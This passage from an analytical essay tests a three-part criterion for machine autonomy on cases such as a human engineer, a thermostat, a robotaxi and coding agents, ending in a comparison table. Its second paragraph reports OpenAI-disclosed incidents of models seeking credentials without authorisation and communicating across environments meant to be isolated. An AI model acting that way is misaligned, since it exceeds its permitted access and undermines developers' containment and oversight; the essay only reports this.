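Memory can even make an agent less independent. If the user once wrote "never change the payment records without asking me", the notes will carry that order into every later session. The user doesn't have to be present, or even remember writing it. Saved notes can extend a person's control over time, just as they extend what the agent has learned.

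On the strict reading, disobedience doesn't remove that control either. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, according to Scripps News, including seeking credentials without authorisation and communicating between environments that were supposed to be isolated. A model that does this has stopped following instructions, but its developer is still entitled to decide what it pursues.

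### A human employee

Suppose a software engineer has worked for a company for a year. She chooses how to solve problems, but her manager assigns them and a colleague reviews her code before release. People would normally say she does her job autonomously, so any interpretation of the criterion that excludes her is too strict.

The programmer meets the learning condition on both readings, because she writes better code than she did a year ago and experience has replaced many of the habits she brought from university. She also meets the persistence condition on both readings, although an evaluator who watched only her work account would see her stop every evening. An evaluator who disregards these nightly breaks should also disregard an agent's pauses between tasks.

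She meets the independence condition on the lenient reading, because nobody tells her which line to write next. She fails it on the strict reading, as the nurse practitioner did, because the company is entitled to decide what she works on. The authority reading is therefore too strong for judging whether someone does a job autonomously, and so is the supervision reading.

Many companies check every change that a human programmer makes, so checking every change that a coding agent makes doesn't necessarily mean the agent isn't autonomous. Google DeepMind's 88% would be more informative next to the share of human engineers' changes that needed someone else's input. If that share were 60%, the agents would look much less dependent than they do now.

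The check also raises a problem for the criterion, because the engineer and the thermostat get the same result on every reading in the first table. The remaining readings of independence barely distinguish them. Both are monitored, since a colleague checks the engineer's code and the family notices when the house is cold. Both can also be redirected, since her manager can move her to another project and the family can turn the dial. Only the origin reading clearly distinguishes them, and every machine fails it.

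One way to repair the independence condition is to ask whether the system accepted the authority over it and can withdraw. The engineer signed a contract, can refuse to do something illegal and can resign, while the thermostat can do none of these. A coding agent that pauses before an irreversible step doesn't qualify either, because it is asking for a decision, not withdrawing. The test is less clear for a conscript, or for someone who can't afford to leave a job, but many people would agree that such a person has less autonomy at work.

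Even with this repair, a program could appear to pass by declining one job in ten at random. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to ask whether the program declined for reasons of its own, which is a question about self-government. The condition would then require much more than operation without human control, and engineers who use the three-part criterion to describe unattended machines would no longer recognise it.

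The three answers under each reading are for learning, persistence and independence, in that order.

| System | Period | Lenient reading | Lenient verdict | Strict reading | Strict verdict | Choice that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with its stored schedule | First winter | Yes, yes, yes | Autonomous | Yes, yes, no | No verdict | Which reading of independence |
| Morris worm, all copies | Release to removal | No, yes, yes | No verdict | No, no, arguable | No verdict | Requiring improvement for learning |
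| Robotaxi, one car | May to November 2026 | No, yes, yes | No verdict | No, yes, no | No verdict | Leaving the engineers outside the boundary |
| Robotaxi fleet with its engineers | May to November 2026 | Not shown, yes, yes | Autonomous if its driving improved | No, yes, no | No verdict | Putting the engineers inside the boundary |
| Coding agent, one session | Four hours | Yes, yes, yes | Autonomous | In part, no, no | No verdict | Ending the period with the session |
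| Coding agent with saved notes | Three months | Yes, yes, yes | Autonomous | In part, doubtful, no | No verdict | Which reading of independence |
| Human employee | One year | Yes, yes, yes | Autonomous | Yes, yes, no | No verdict, so the reading is too strong | Which reading of independence |
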